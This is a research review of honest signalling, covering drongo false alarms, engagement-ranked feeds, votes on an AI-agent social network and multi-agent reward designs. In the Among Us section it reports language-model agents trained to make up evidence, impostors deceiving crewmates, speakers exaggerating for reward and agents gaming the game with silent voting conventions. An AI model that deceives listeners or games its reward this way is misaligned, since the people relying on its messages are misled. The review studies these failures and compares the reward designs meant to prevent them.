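A babbler holding food has more reason to doubt an alarm, because it has something for drongos to steal. If just one alarm in 20 were true then, fleeing would make sense only if the babbler's life were worth more than 2,000 meals. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured how often a babbler that ignores a true alarm gets caught.

Drongos also help babblers in a way unrelated to alarms. A drongo perched above a foraging group makes a quiet "twank" every four or five seconds, so the babblers know it is there. In *Singing for Your Supper* (2011), Radford, Bell and colleagues compared babblers' behavior in the two minutes before and after a drongo started to keep watch, using 116 pairs of observations. Once the drongo was there, babblers caught more food per minute, looked up less often, spread out more widely and fed more in the open.

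A drongo might choose to perch where food is plentiful, so the researchers also played recorded twanks to eight groups from a loudspeaker. The babblers again looked up less and caught more food than they did when the loudspeaker played background noise. The sound alone therefore caused the change, although they generally benefited less than when they heard one of their own group keeping watch.

Radford and colleagues suggest that the drongo's call may have begun as manipulation. Babblers that hear it find more food and venture into the open, which gives the drongo more chances to steal, so it gains by calling even if it has no interest in the babblers' welfare. This is the best field evidence for Jaques and colleagues' hypothesis that a speaker seeking influence will end up sending useful messages. The call changes what babblers do, benefits the drongo and leaves the babblers with more food.

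However, the study does not show that babblers gain from drongos overall. The researchers discarded any observation that included an alarm call, and drongos use false alarms in many of their thefts, so the measured gain leaves out much of what the babblers lose.

The babblers' own behaviour is better evidence of the balance, because they can drive a drongo away and so nearly close the channel. Ridley and Raihani found that the babblers' response depends on group size. A small group has few birds to spare as lookouts. When a drongo is present, the babblers in a small group keep watch less and respond strongly to its alarms. A large group posts more lookouts when a drongo is around, rarely responds to its alarms and chases it off. The drongo steals less from large groups as a result.

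This pattern fits the defence well. Babblers heed the drongo's warnings only when they have no good substitute for them. But the small groups still lose food to false alarms, which they tolerate because losing the true alarms would probably be worse. Drongos can therefore take the most from the babblers that have no alternative.

### What happens when a drongo repeats or changes its call

Flower et al. report that an individual drongo uses 17 types of alarm call on average. Of the 51 types recorded in false alarms, six are the drongo's own and 45 imitate other species.

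To test the effect of imitation, the researchers gave food to 20 babblers, played each one four calls, 20 minutes apart, and measured how long it took to start feeding again. Babblers stopped for longer after a drongo's imitation of a starling's or babbler's alarm than after the drongo's own alarm. The two imitations worked about equally well. Flower et al. suggest that starlings may be reliable at warning of real threats. If so, other birds' honest calls help to maintain the response that a drongo benefits from when it copies starlings. A language model can similarly rely on the meanings that words already have.

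A second experiment tested whether babblers learn to discount false alarms. Each of 22 babblers heard three alarms, again 20 minutes apart. When all three were the same type, the babblers responded for less time to the third than to the first. When the third alarm was a new type, their response was as long as before. This held whether the alarm changed from the drongo's own to an imitation or the other way round.

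Wild drongos seem to take advantage of this. In 151 recorded repeat attempts to rob the same target, drongos changed their call 74% of the time. They were more likely to change it after a failed attempt, and those that did then succeeded more often than those that repeated the call. This difference in success rests on 60 attempts and is only just statistically significant. The drongos also chose when to switch, so they may have switched when the next theft would have been easier anyway. The playback experiment is stronger evidence because the researchers decided which babblers heard a new call.

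Jaques and colleagues argued that an unreliable speaker loses its influence over time. The babblers did become distrustful within three calls, but they distrusted the sound rather than the drongo. A speaker with several signals may therefore lose the influence of only one at a time. An influence reward would give a speaker the same reason to switch symbols if its listeners learned about each symbol separately. However, Flower et al. note that targets may eventually get used to a drongo's whole repertoire, and that animals able to recognise individuals could judge a caller by its record across all its calls.

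Some birds take the caller's identity into account. Siberian jays live in territorial groups and give warning calls at perched predators. A neighbour that intrudes on a territory may give the same call with no predator present, to get at food. In *Who do you trust?*, Cunha and Griesser (2021) played recorded warnings to breeding jays. The jays fled sooner and stayed away longer when the caller was a former member of their group than when it was a neighbour or a stranger. Responding this way protects a jay from a neighbour's false alarms even if the neighbour has several calls to choose from, but the jay may also ignore a neighbour's true warning.

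### Feeds that rank posts by predicted reaction

A social media platform usually has many more posts than a user will read. An engagement-based ranking algorithm predicts how likely the user is to react to each post and puts the posts with the highest predictions first. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten types of reaction, including replying, retweeting and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes.

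The algorithm acts as a speaker by choosing which user-written posts to pass on. It selects them for their expected effect on the reader, whether or not the reader benefits. A reply counts in the post's favour even if the reader wrote it to complain.

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues audited this algorithm for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). They recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them during collection. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then saw both sets of tweets in random order and answered questions about each tweet.

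The researchers compared the algorithm's tweets with a chronological list for the same person, rather than assigning people to different feeds. This separates the effect of the ranking from that of the person's choice of whom to follow. An earlier finding that angry posts get more reactions does not separate the two, because people may simply follow angry accounts. The table gives the average difference between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones in standard deviations, a measure of how widely the ratings of the chronological tweets were spread.

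| Participants' rating | Difference (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Author's anger, all tweets | +0.47 |
| Author's anger, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Author's hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger, all tweets | +0.27 |
| Reader's opinion of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets | −0.18 |

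The algorithm therefore selected angrier and more hostile tweets than the chronological list contained, and reading them made people angrier and lowered their opinion of the other side. GPT-4 rated the tweets similarly, so the result probably does not come from participants misjudging the tweets' tone.

Participants liked the algorithm's tweets slightly better overall, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological timeline. Twitter's internal experiments had also found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than without it. A feed can hold people's attention and be mildly welcome on average while including a type of post they would rather not see. As with the speaker that lied once in 20 messages, a user who finds the feed worthwhile as a whole has no reason to abandon it, and Twitter users could have switched to the chronological timeline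 at any time.

The readers' preferences are only a rough measure of what benefited them, since someone may not want to see upsetting news that they need to know, and may enjoy a flattering falsehood. The survey also did not ask whether the tweets were true. The audit is therefore good evidence that ranking by reaction favours anger and hostility, and moderate evidence that it gives people political posts they do not want, but it provides no evidence about accuracy.

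Milli and colleagues also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets that each person had rated, keeping the ten that the person most wanted to see. The resulting list was less angry and hostile than the algorithm's, but mainly because it had fewer tweets by the reader's political opponents and fewer tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents remained about as common as before. Ranking by readers' stated wishes therefore partly corrected the algorithm's bias towards anger but may have added a bias towards agreement.

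### How much a ranked feed changes its readers

A change in someone's feelings right after reading a tweet may not last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues (2023) on the ranking algorithms of Facebook and Instagram. The experiment found no significant effect on users' hostility towards their political opponents, measured between two weeks and three months after it began. The two results are compatible, since one concerns a reaction to a particular tweet and the other a general attitude. But the null result is evidence against the claim that ranking by reaction makes people lastingly more hostile, at least over a few months.

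Neither study measures how ranking changes what people write. If angry posts reach more readers, people may learn to write more of them. These posts would then appear in chronological feeds too, so comparing the two kinds of feed would miss this part of the effect. Users are also more likely to follow accounts that the algorithm has shown them, so the algorithm had some influence on the chronological list in the audit.

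The participants in the audit were not typical either. Of the sample, 53% were aged 18 to 34, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a large national survey in 2020, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. They also had to consider every tweet, including some they would normally have scrolled past.

Even with these limits, the defence is harder for feed readers to learn than for the babblers a drongo deceives. A babbler soon finds out whether an alarm was false, because no hawk appears and its food is gone. Someone who spends two minutes on an infuriating post loses only those two minutes and may never learn whether it was accurate. With such a small loss and so little feedback, even years of practice may not teach readers to stop reacting, while the ranking algorithm gets a record of every reply.

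### Votes on a social network for AI agents

Moltbook could in principle show what happens when language models both write and read the posts. It is a discussion site that opened in late January 2026 and admits only AI agents, according to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026). As on Reddit, agents post, comment and vote on one another's contributions, and each builds up a score called karma.

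Votes on the site carry little information about quality. *Form Without Function* (2026) counted about 3.2 million upvotes on posts, but 53.9% of posts received none, while one received 7,858. Downvotes amounted to only 0.6% of upvotes. Of 6.7 million comments, 97.3% received no upvotes. Readers can therefore infer almost nothing about a post's quality from a low score, because poor posts and unread posts usually score the same.

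Replies and votes also measure different things. Agents mostly react to a comment by replying rather than voting. In *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026), upvotes rose more slowly than comments, so a post with ten times as many comments as another tended to have less than ten times as many upvotes. Judging influence by replies could therefore produce a different ranking of posts than judging it by votes.

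*The Moltbook Files* (2026) reports that agreeable content attracts upvotes and rises in the rankings, and that agents drift further towards seeking approval. This is nearly the opposite of the Twitter audit, where angry posts did well. The difference suggests that the content favoured by a reward for reactions depends heavily on the audience. The audience also affected the results for models tuned to simulated readers.

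An agent's votes may reflect its instructions as much as its judgement. In *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), researchers told their own agents to read the 25 newest posts, comment on some and upvote everything they found interesting. Such a vote records interest, and the agent gains or loses nothing if the post turns out to be false. Moltbook's listeners therefore have less reason to become selective than babblers or human readers do. The site was also only a few months old when researchers collected these figures.

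The accounts may not all belong to independent agents. *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) warns that one person may control several agents and that some posts may come from people imitating agents. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) found one account that had posted 6,384 times in 15 days, or about 426 times a day. That rate suggests the account was automated, but it does not show whether the others were.

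No fact-check of a broad sample of Moltbook posts seems to have been published, so nobody can say whether accurate posts earn more votes or replies there than inaccurate ones. *The Moltbook Files* reports that training language models on text from the site lowered their scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy. But the models could have become less accurate by picking up the site's style, even if most of the posts were true.

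## Tested ways to reward usefulness instead of effect

Platforms rank posts by reactions partly because reactions are easy to count, and influence rewards appeal for a similar reason. A reward that comes closer to measuring usefulness needs more information. Researchers have tested rewards that use the right answer to a question, the listener's payoffs or other agents' opinions of the speaker. What such a reward can guarantee depends largely on which information it uses and whether that information can be trusted.

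### Paying for movement towards the truth

*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) rewarded speakers for making their listeners' beliefs more accurate. The speakers were language models playing a version of the video game Among Us. Four crewmates do tasks in a small grid of rooms while one impostor, whose identity they don't know, tries to kill them. When a player reports a body, the surviving players each speak twice and then vote on whom to eject. The crewmates win if they eject the impostor or finish all their tasks, and the impostor wins if only one crewmate is left.

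Before the discussion and between messages, the program asks each living crewmate whom it would vote for and records the probability it gives to each player. These surveys do not affect the game. If B is the sum of the probabilities that living crewmates give to the true impostor, a crewmate's reward for a message is

r = B(after the message) − B(before the message)

Suppose three living crewmates each give the true impostor a probability of 1/3, so B is 1. If a message raises these probabilities to 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, B rises to 1.8 and the speaker earns 0.8. The impostor's speaking reward has the opposite sign, so it earns reward when crewmates become less confident that it is the impostor.

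An influence reward would count a change in either direction, and in the earlier alarm example it was highest when the alarm sounded on half of all occasions. If the speaker were instead rewarded for the listener's belief in the truth, switching from truthful alarms to sounding the alarm on half of all occasions would lower its average reward from 0.095 to 0.005, provided the listener knows the speaker's code.

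This reward also removes the gain from leading a listener through inferior options, because the changes in belief always add up to the difference between the listener's first and final beliefs. In the earlier example with eight options, a speaker gained influence by starting with the fourth-best option and working up to the best. If the reward counted only the listener's belief about which option is best, the speaker would earn 7/8 whether it did this or named the best option at once, though it would still have little reason to name it sooner.

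### What the speaking reward added

Sarkar and colleagues tested several versions of the training on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, using three random seeds. The untrained model won fewer than 20% of games, as did a version with 7 billion parameters. Training on the game's own rewards helped significantly, but the agents were still poor at identifying the impostor. Adding a listening objective, which trained each crewmate to give the true impostor a high probability, raised the win rate sharply. Adding the speaking reward as well made the win rate twice as high as training on the game's rewards alone.

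The speaking reward accounted for a relatively small part of this increase. Even without it, crewmates wrote coherent messages and often shared their suspicions. The doubled win rate therefore mainly supports teaching listeners to interpret evidence, and only weakly supports the speaking reward.

When the researchers also spent several rounds training impostors to beat the crewmates, the crewmates' win rate settled between 51% and 56%. The impostors learned to accuse others in the crewmates' style, and crewmates who had not seen the killing sometimes believed them.

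Crewmates also lied, sometimes making up evidence to persuade the others to eject the player who really was the impostor. The reward allows this because it depends only on the listeners' belief about who the impostor is. A crewmate that invents a sighting of the impostor near the body makes that belief more accurate, even though it misleads the listeners about where players were. Sarkar and colleagues considered this behaviour potentially dangerous outside the game and recommended further work on truthfulness.

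The formula also rewards an unsure speaker for exaggerating. Suppose a crewmate thinks there is a 60% chance that Green is the impostor and a 40% chance that Blue is. If its listener adopts the same probabilities, the listener's belief in the true impostor will average 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. If the crewmate instead convinces the listener that Green is certainly guilty, the average rises to 0.6, which gives the crewmate a higher expected reward.

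A logarithmic reward removes this incentive. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) uses one to reward a speaker for lowering its listeners' surprisal at the true answer. Surprisal is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the listener gives to that answer. In the example, the speaker now does better to convey its doubt, because the listener's surprisal averages 0.97 bits if it adopts the speaker's probabilities and 2.67 bits if the speaker persuades it that Green is 99% likely to be guilty.

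The same design penalizes false statements separately, based on the environment's check of each statement. If a speaker later corrects its own false statement, the program calculates the reward for the correction as if the speaker had never made the false statement. Otherwise, a speaker could mislead its listeners and then earn reward for correcting itself.

### Why this reward needs a known answer

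Sarkar and colleagues could calculate B because the program had assigned the role of impostor. If the impostor's identity were unknown during training, the survey could measure whether the crewmates had become more confident but not whether they were right. Training could then reward confidence, which is close to rewarding influence again. After training, the agents can play without being told who the impostor is.

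This is practical for games, mathematics problems with known solutions and past events. It is harder for questions without an agreed answer, such as which of two policies a voter should prefer. A designer could use another model as the judge, but the speaker would then be rewarded for persuading the judge.

Someone also has to choose the question, which Sarkar and colleagues list as a limitation because a different task may depend on different facts. A speaker could also earn the full reward for an accurate belief that doesn't help the listener, as in the earlier case where the prize was announced before the two agents could agree to share it.

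A group can score well without communicating in the ordinary sense. When Sarkar and colleagues trained all the crewmates at once, the crewmates sometimes learned to stay silent and vote out the only player who spoke. This produced nearly perfect win rates at first, but an impostor could defeat the convention by staying silent too. The researchers prevented such conventions by keeping one crewmate's policy fixed.

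### Making the message worth following

If no one knows the right answer but the designer can estimate the listener's payoffs, the speaker's training can include a constraint instead. *Information Design in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2023) lets a speaker pursue its own reward as long as the listener does best by following its messages. Economists call this an obedience constraint, and it comes from the same theory as the example of the prosecutor and the judge.

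In the simplest version, each message recommends an action. Let P(s) be the probability of situation s, φ(a | s) the probability that the speaker recommends action a in that situation, and u(a, s) the listener's payoff. The constraint is

Σ P(s) φ(a | s) [ u(a, s) − u(a′, s) ] ≥ 0

for every recommended action a and every alternative a′, where the sum runs over all situations. On the occasions when the speaker recommends a, the listener must on average do at least as well with a as with any other action.

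In the alarm example, suppose the speaker announces every predator and raises the alarm on a share x of all occasions. The left-hand side of the constraint, for fleeing instead of staying, is then 0.5 − x. The constraint therefore allows any alarm rate up to 50%, and a rate of 50% also earns the most influence reward. Adding the constraint to an influence reward would make the channel harder to ruin, but in this example it would not make the speaker more honest.

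Obedience also does not require the speaker to share everything it knows, so the speaker could still recommend the fourth-best of eight options first.

### Why learning agents need a looser constraint

A speaker that is still learning will sometimes make bad recommendations. Lin and colleagues argue that if each message corresponds to just one action, the listener either obeys or ignores the speaker completely, and a few mistakes can lead to the equilibrium where the listener ignores every message. They therefore let messages describe the situation instead of naming an action. Their extended constraint requires that the listener's usual response to the message it receives does at least as well as its usual response to any other message. They prove that the speaker's best result is the same under this constraint as under the original one.

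Training a speaker with the extended constraint requires the listener's policy and an estimate of how much reward the listener will earn after each action. Lin and colleagues assume that a simulator supplies both during training. A speaker that meets an independent listener would have to estimate both itself, and errors in those estimates could make the constraint worthless.

They also changed how the speaker learns. An ordinary policy gradient treats a message as an action and makes it more likely if the speaker's reward was high. Their signalling gradient adds a term for the listener's response:

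∇V ∝ E[ W(s, a) × ( ∇ log φ(m | s) + ∇ log π(a | m) ) ]

Here V is the speaker's expected total reward, and W(s, a) is the speaker's expected total reward after the listener takes action a in situation s. The speaker sends message m with probability φ(m | s), and the listener then takes action a with probability π(a | m). ∇ gives the direction in which a small change to the speaker's parameters would increase a quantity fastest.

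Lin and colleagues say that the ordinary gradient is biased because it lacks the second term. This claim is questionable if the listener's policy is fixed, because the ordinary gradient already averages over the listener's responses to each message. The second term may still help in practice by giving the speaker a more direct signal of how its message affected the listener.

### Recommendation letters

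In their clearest test, a professor writes letters about students and a company decides whom to hire. A third of the students are strong. The company gains 1 point for hiring a strong student and loses 1 for hiring a weak one, while the professor gains 1 for every hire. Without informative letters, the company should hire nobody.

Lin and colleagues also tested DIAL, an older method that passes the listener's learning signal back to the speaker. In effect, DIAL trains the professor to increase the company's reward, without regard to the professor's own. The table shows the outcome each method reached and the theoretical payoff per student for that outcome.

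| Training method | Letters | Professor | Company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary or signalling gradient, no constraint | Company ignores them | 0 | 0 |
| Either gradient with the obedience constraint | Recommend strong students and almost half of weak ones | Just under 2/3 | Just above 0 |
| DIAL | Honest | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The constraint made the channel work, but nearly all of the benefit went to the professor. The group's total is 2/3 whether the letters are honest or exaggerated, so it cannot be used to tell them apart. In this direct comparison, training the speaker on the listener's reward gave the company all the information it needed, while making messages worth following did not.

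A designer can make the constraint stricter by requiring the listener to gain more than a set margin from following a message. In the alarm example, a margin of 0.3 points would limit alarms to 20% of occasions, and three in four alarms would still be false. A margin of 0.45 would allow only true alarms, and no code could satisfy a larger one, so the designer needs a good idea of how much the listener could gain. Lin and colleagues found that the professor became more honest as they raised the margin and the penalty for breaking the constraint, until it was already very honest.

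In a second task, only the listener could move around a grid, and only the speaker could see the apples. The listener was rewarded for reaching green apples, and the speaker was rewarded when the listener reached red ones. Lin and colleagues concluded that the signalling gradient was essential in this longer task, although it had made no difference in the letter task. They also found that the speaker earned less reward when the listener could see more for itself. Giving listeners their own sources of information may therefore protect them even if the speaker's reward function stays the same.

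### Paying the speaker a share of the listener's gain

DIAL's result suggests rewarding the speaker when the listener does well. In the alarm example, if the speaker's only reward is a share of the listener's, however small, its best choice is to send truthful alarms. The listener loses 1 point for each false alarm and 9 for each missing one, so the speaker loses reward from either error.

Jaques and colleagues tested a reward of this kind in Cleanup and Harvest. For agent k, it was

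rₖ = eₖ + η Σ eᵢ

where eₖ is the agent's own environmental reward, the sum covers the other agents' environmental rewards, and η is the weight on them. The researchers tried weights from 0 to 2 and found that 0.85 worked best in both games. Agents with this reward collected more as a group than agents that cared only about their own apples. The experiment did not give them a message channel, so it shows how shared rewards affect behaviour in general and not what a speaker would send.

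Some agents in Cleanup received nothing, and an invented example shows why training may not correct this. Suppose one agent cleans the river all day while four others collect 20 apples each. The cleaner collects none, but its training reward is 0.85 × 80 = 68. If it stopped to collect 10 apples and the others' harvests fell to 15 each, the reward would fall to 10 + 0.85 × 60 = 61, so it learns to keep cleaning.

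*Gossip Agents* (Wu and Silva, 2026) cites a similar result from McKee and colleagues, who found that altruistic agents could raise the group's total reward while in effect supporting selfish ones. A speaker rewarded for the group's total might likewise send one listener to do work that mainly benefits the others. To protect a particular listener, the designer would have to count that listener's reward separately or set a minimum reward for each agent.

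### Finding out how much one message helped

A listener's total reward does not show how much each message helped. *Bridging Blind Spots With Words* (2026) deals with this problem in a system where several speakers see different views of a scene and one listener, whose parameters stay fixed during training, answers a question about it. The shared reward is the probability the listener assigns to the correct answer, so every speaker receives the same amount even if its message contributed nothing.

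Suppose the listener assigns the right answer a probability of 0.9 after hearing everyone. It would have assigned 0.3 without the first speaker's message, and still 0.9 without the second's. A shared reward gives each speaker 0.9, while a reward for the difference each message makes gives the first 0.6 and the second 0.

*Bridging Blind Spots With Words* compares the shared reward with two rewards that measure the difference a speaker's message makes. One withholds the message, which also makes there seem to be fewer observers. The other replaces it with a different message from the same speaker, so the number of observers stays the same. All three rewards use the correct answer, so the comparison tests how to divide credit for a useful result, not whether to reward usefulness or influence.

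A training program can reward an agent for another agent's results only if it can observe those results. Jaques and colleagues considered this requirement a drawback of shared rewards, and their influence reward avoided it. A single organisation that trains all the agents can read every reward. Independent owners may keep their agents' rewards private or misreport them, and a person has no reward that a program can read. In either case, developers have to use substitutes such as approval or continued use, which the speaker may be able to raise without helping the listener.

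Predicting a listener's results is an appealing alternative. Jaques and colleagues suggested that agents could develop a form of empathy by simulating how their actions would affect another agent's expected future reward. This would come closer to measuring benefit than an influence reward does, but the simulation could be wrong, and the designer would have to reward only increases in the listener's expected reward. One of the rewards in *PIMAEX* worked similarly.

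### Reputation that follows an agent to new partners

A reputation system could protect listeners that meet a speaker only once by letting them learn from the speaker's earlier partners. Wu and Silva tested such a system in a prisoner's dilemma and in Harvest.

Each agent forms an opinion between −1 and 1 of the others it observes. Agents within a chosen distance then average their opinions. An agent's reputation is the average of recent opinions about it across the whole population, and its training reward is

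reward = environmental reward + reputation

In the prisoner's dilemma, 15 agents played in groups of up to five that changed every round. Agents always formed a better opinion of a cooperator, but they formed a worse opinion of a defector only if they had cooperated themselves. Agents learned to defect when there were no reputations, but with reputations they cooperated in about 95% of rounds, whether opinions spread to some agents or to all.

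The added reward may explain most of this result. An agent that cooperates among cooperators earns 2 points a round and eventually has a reputation of 1, for a total of 3. A persistent defector among the same agents earns 3 points but eventually has a reputation of −1, for a total of 2. Like the extra $5 in the earlier example, the added reward changes the game, so agents would have a reason to cooperate even if their reputation didn't affect how others treated them.

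In Harvest, ten agents lowered their opinion of any agent that took one of the last apples in view or attacked an agent in good standing, and raised their opinion of any that stood next to one of the last apples without taking it. Over ten runs, agents with reputations came to collect more than 110 apples each on average, compared with about 50 for those without. Spreading opinions to everyone produced the highest total but lowered equality. Wu and Silva suggest that agents with a bad reputation could no longer escape it, because everyone knew to attack them. Sharing opinions only among nearby agents kept most of the gains without this loss.

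### False gossip

Wu and Silva's agents pass on their opinions automatically and truthfully rather than learning what to say, so the experiment does not test false gossip. Wu and Silva acknowledge that strategic agents could spread false opinions of competitors or hide unfavourable information about themselves. The opinions also rate how agents harvest or play, not whether their messages are accurate. The experiment therefore shows that reputations can change behaviour, but not that they make speakers honest.

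The averaging rule looks vulnerable to a persistent liar. Suppose nine of the ten Harvest agents share opinions about the tenth. Eight are honest and start with an opinion of 1, while the ninth always reports −1. If nobody observes the tenth agent again, the honest agents' opinion falls to 0.78 after one round of averaging and below zero after six. New observations would counteract this, and agents could learn to give some sources less weight. But they would then need to judge who gossips honestly, which is the original problem.

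Gossip is itself a message that listeners cannot verify. If agents were trained to gossip with an influence reward, they could earn that reward as easily by damaging an honest agent's reputation as by exposing a dishonest agent. A reputation for honesty would have to depend at least partly on evidence that speakers do not control, such as the listeners' results or a later check of the facts.

### What each change guarantees

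The table compares the changes assuming that the information they use is correct and that the speaker finds the best code for its reward. The comparison for the obedience constraint applies to a speaker that is otherwise rewarded for influence.

| Change | Information needed | Guarantee | Best code in the alarm example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for belief in the truth | The right answer and the listener's beliefs | Accuracy on the chosen question, if the speaker knows the answer | No false alarms |
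| Require obedience | The listener's policy and payoffs | Listener benefit only in the weak sense that following is no worse than other responses | 90% of alarms false |
| Pay a share of the listener's gain | The listener's reward with and without the message | Listener benefit; group benefit if the reward counts everyone's gain, though some members may lose | No false alarms |
| Add a reputation reward | Observations of conduct and honest reports | None of these by itself | Depends on what earns a good reputation |

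Sarkar and colleagues, Lin and colleagues, and Wu and Silva did not compare their methods with Jaques and colleagues' influence reward, so their results cannot show how much more a listener would gain if one of these rewards replaced it. Jaques and colleagues trained agents with influence rewards and agents with shared rewards in the same two games, but they gave a message channel only to some of the influence agents. A direct test would give the shared-reward agents the same channel and measure each listener's own reward when the messages it receives are intact and when they are shuffled.
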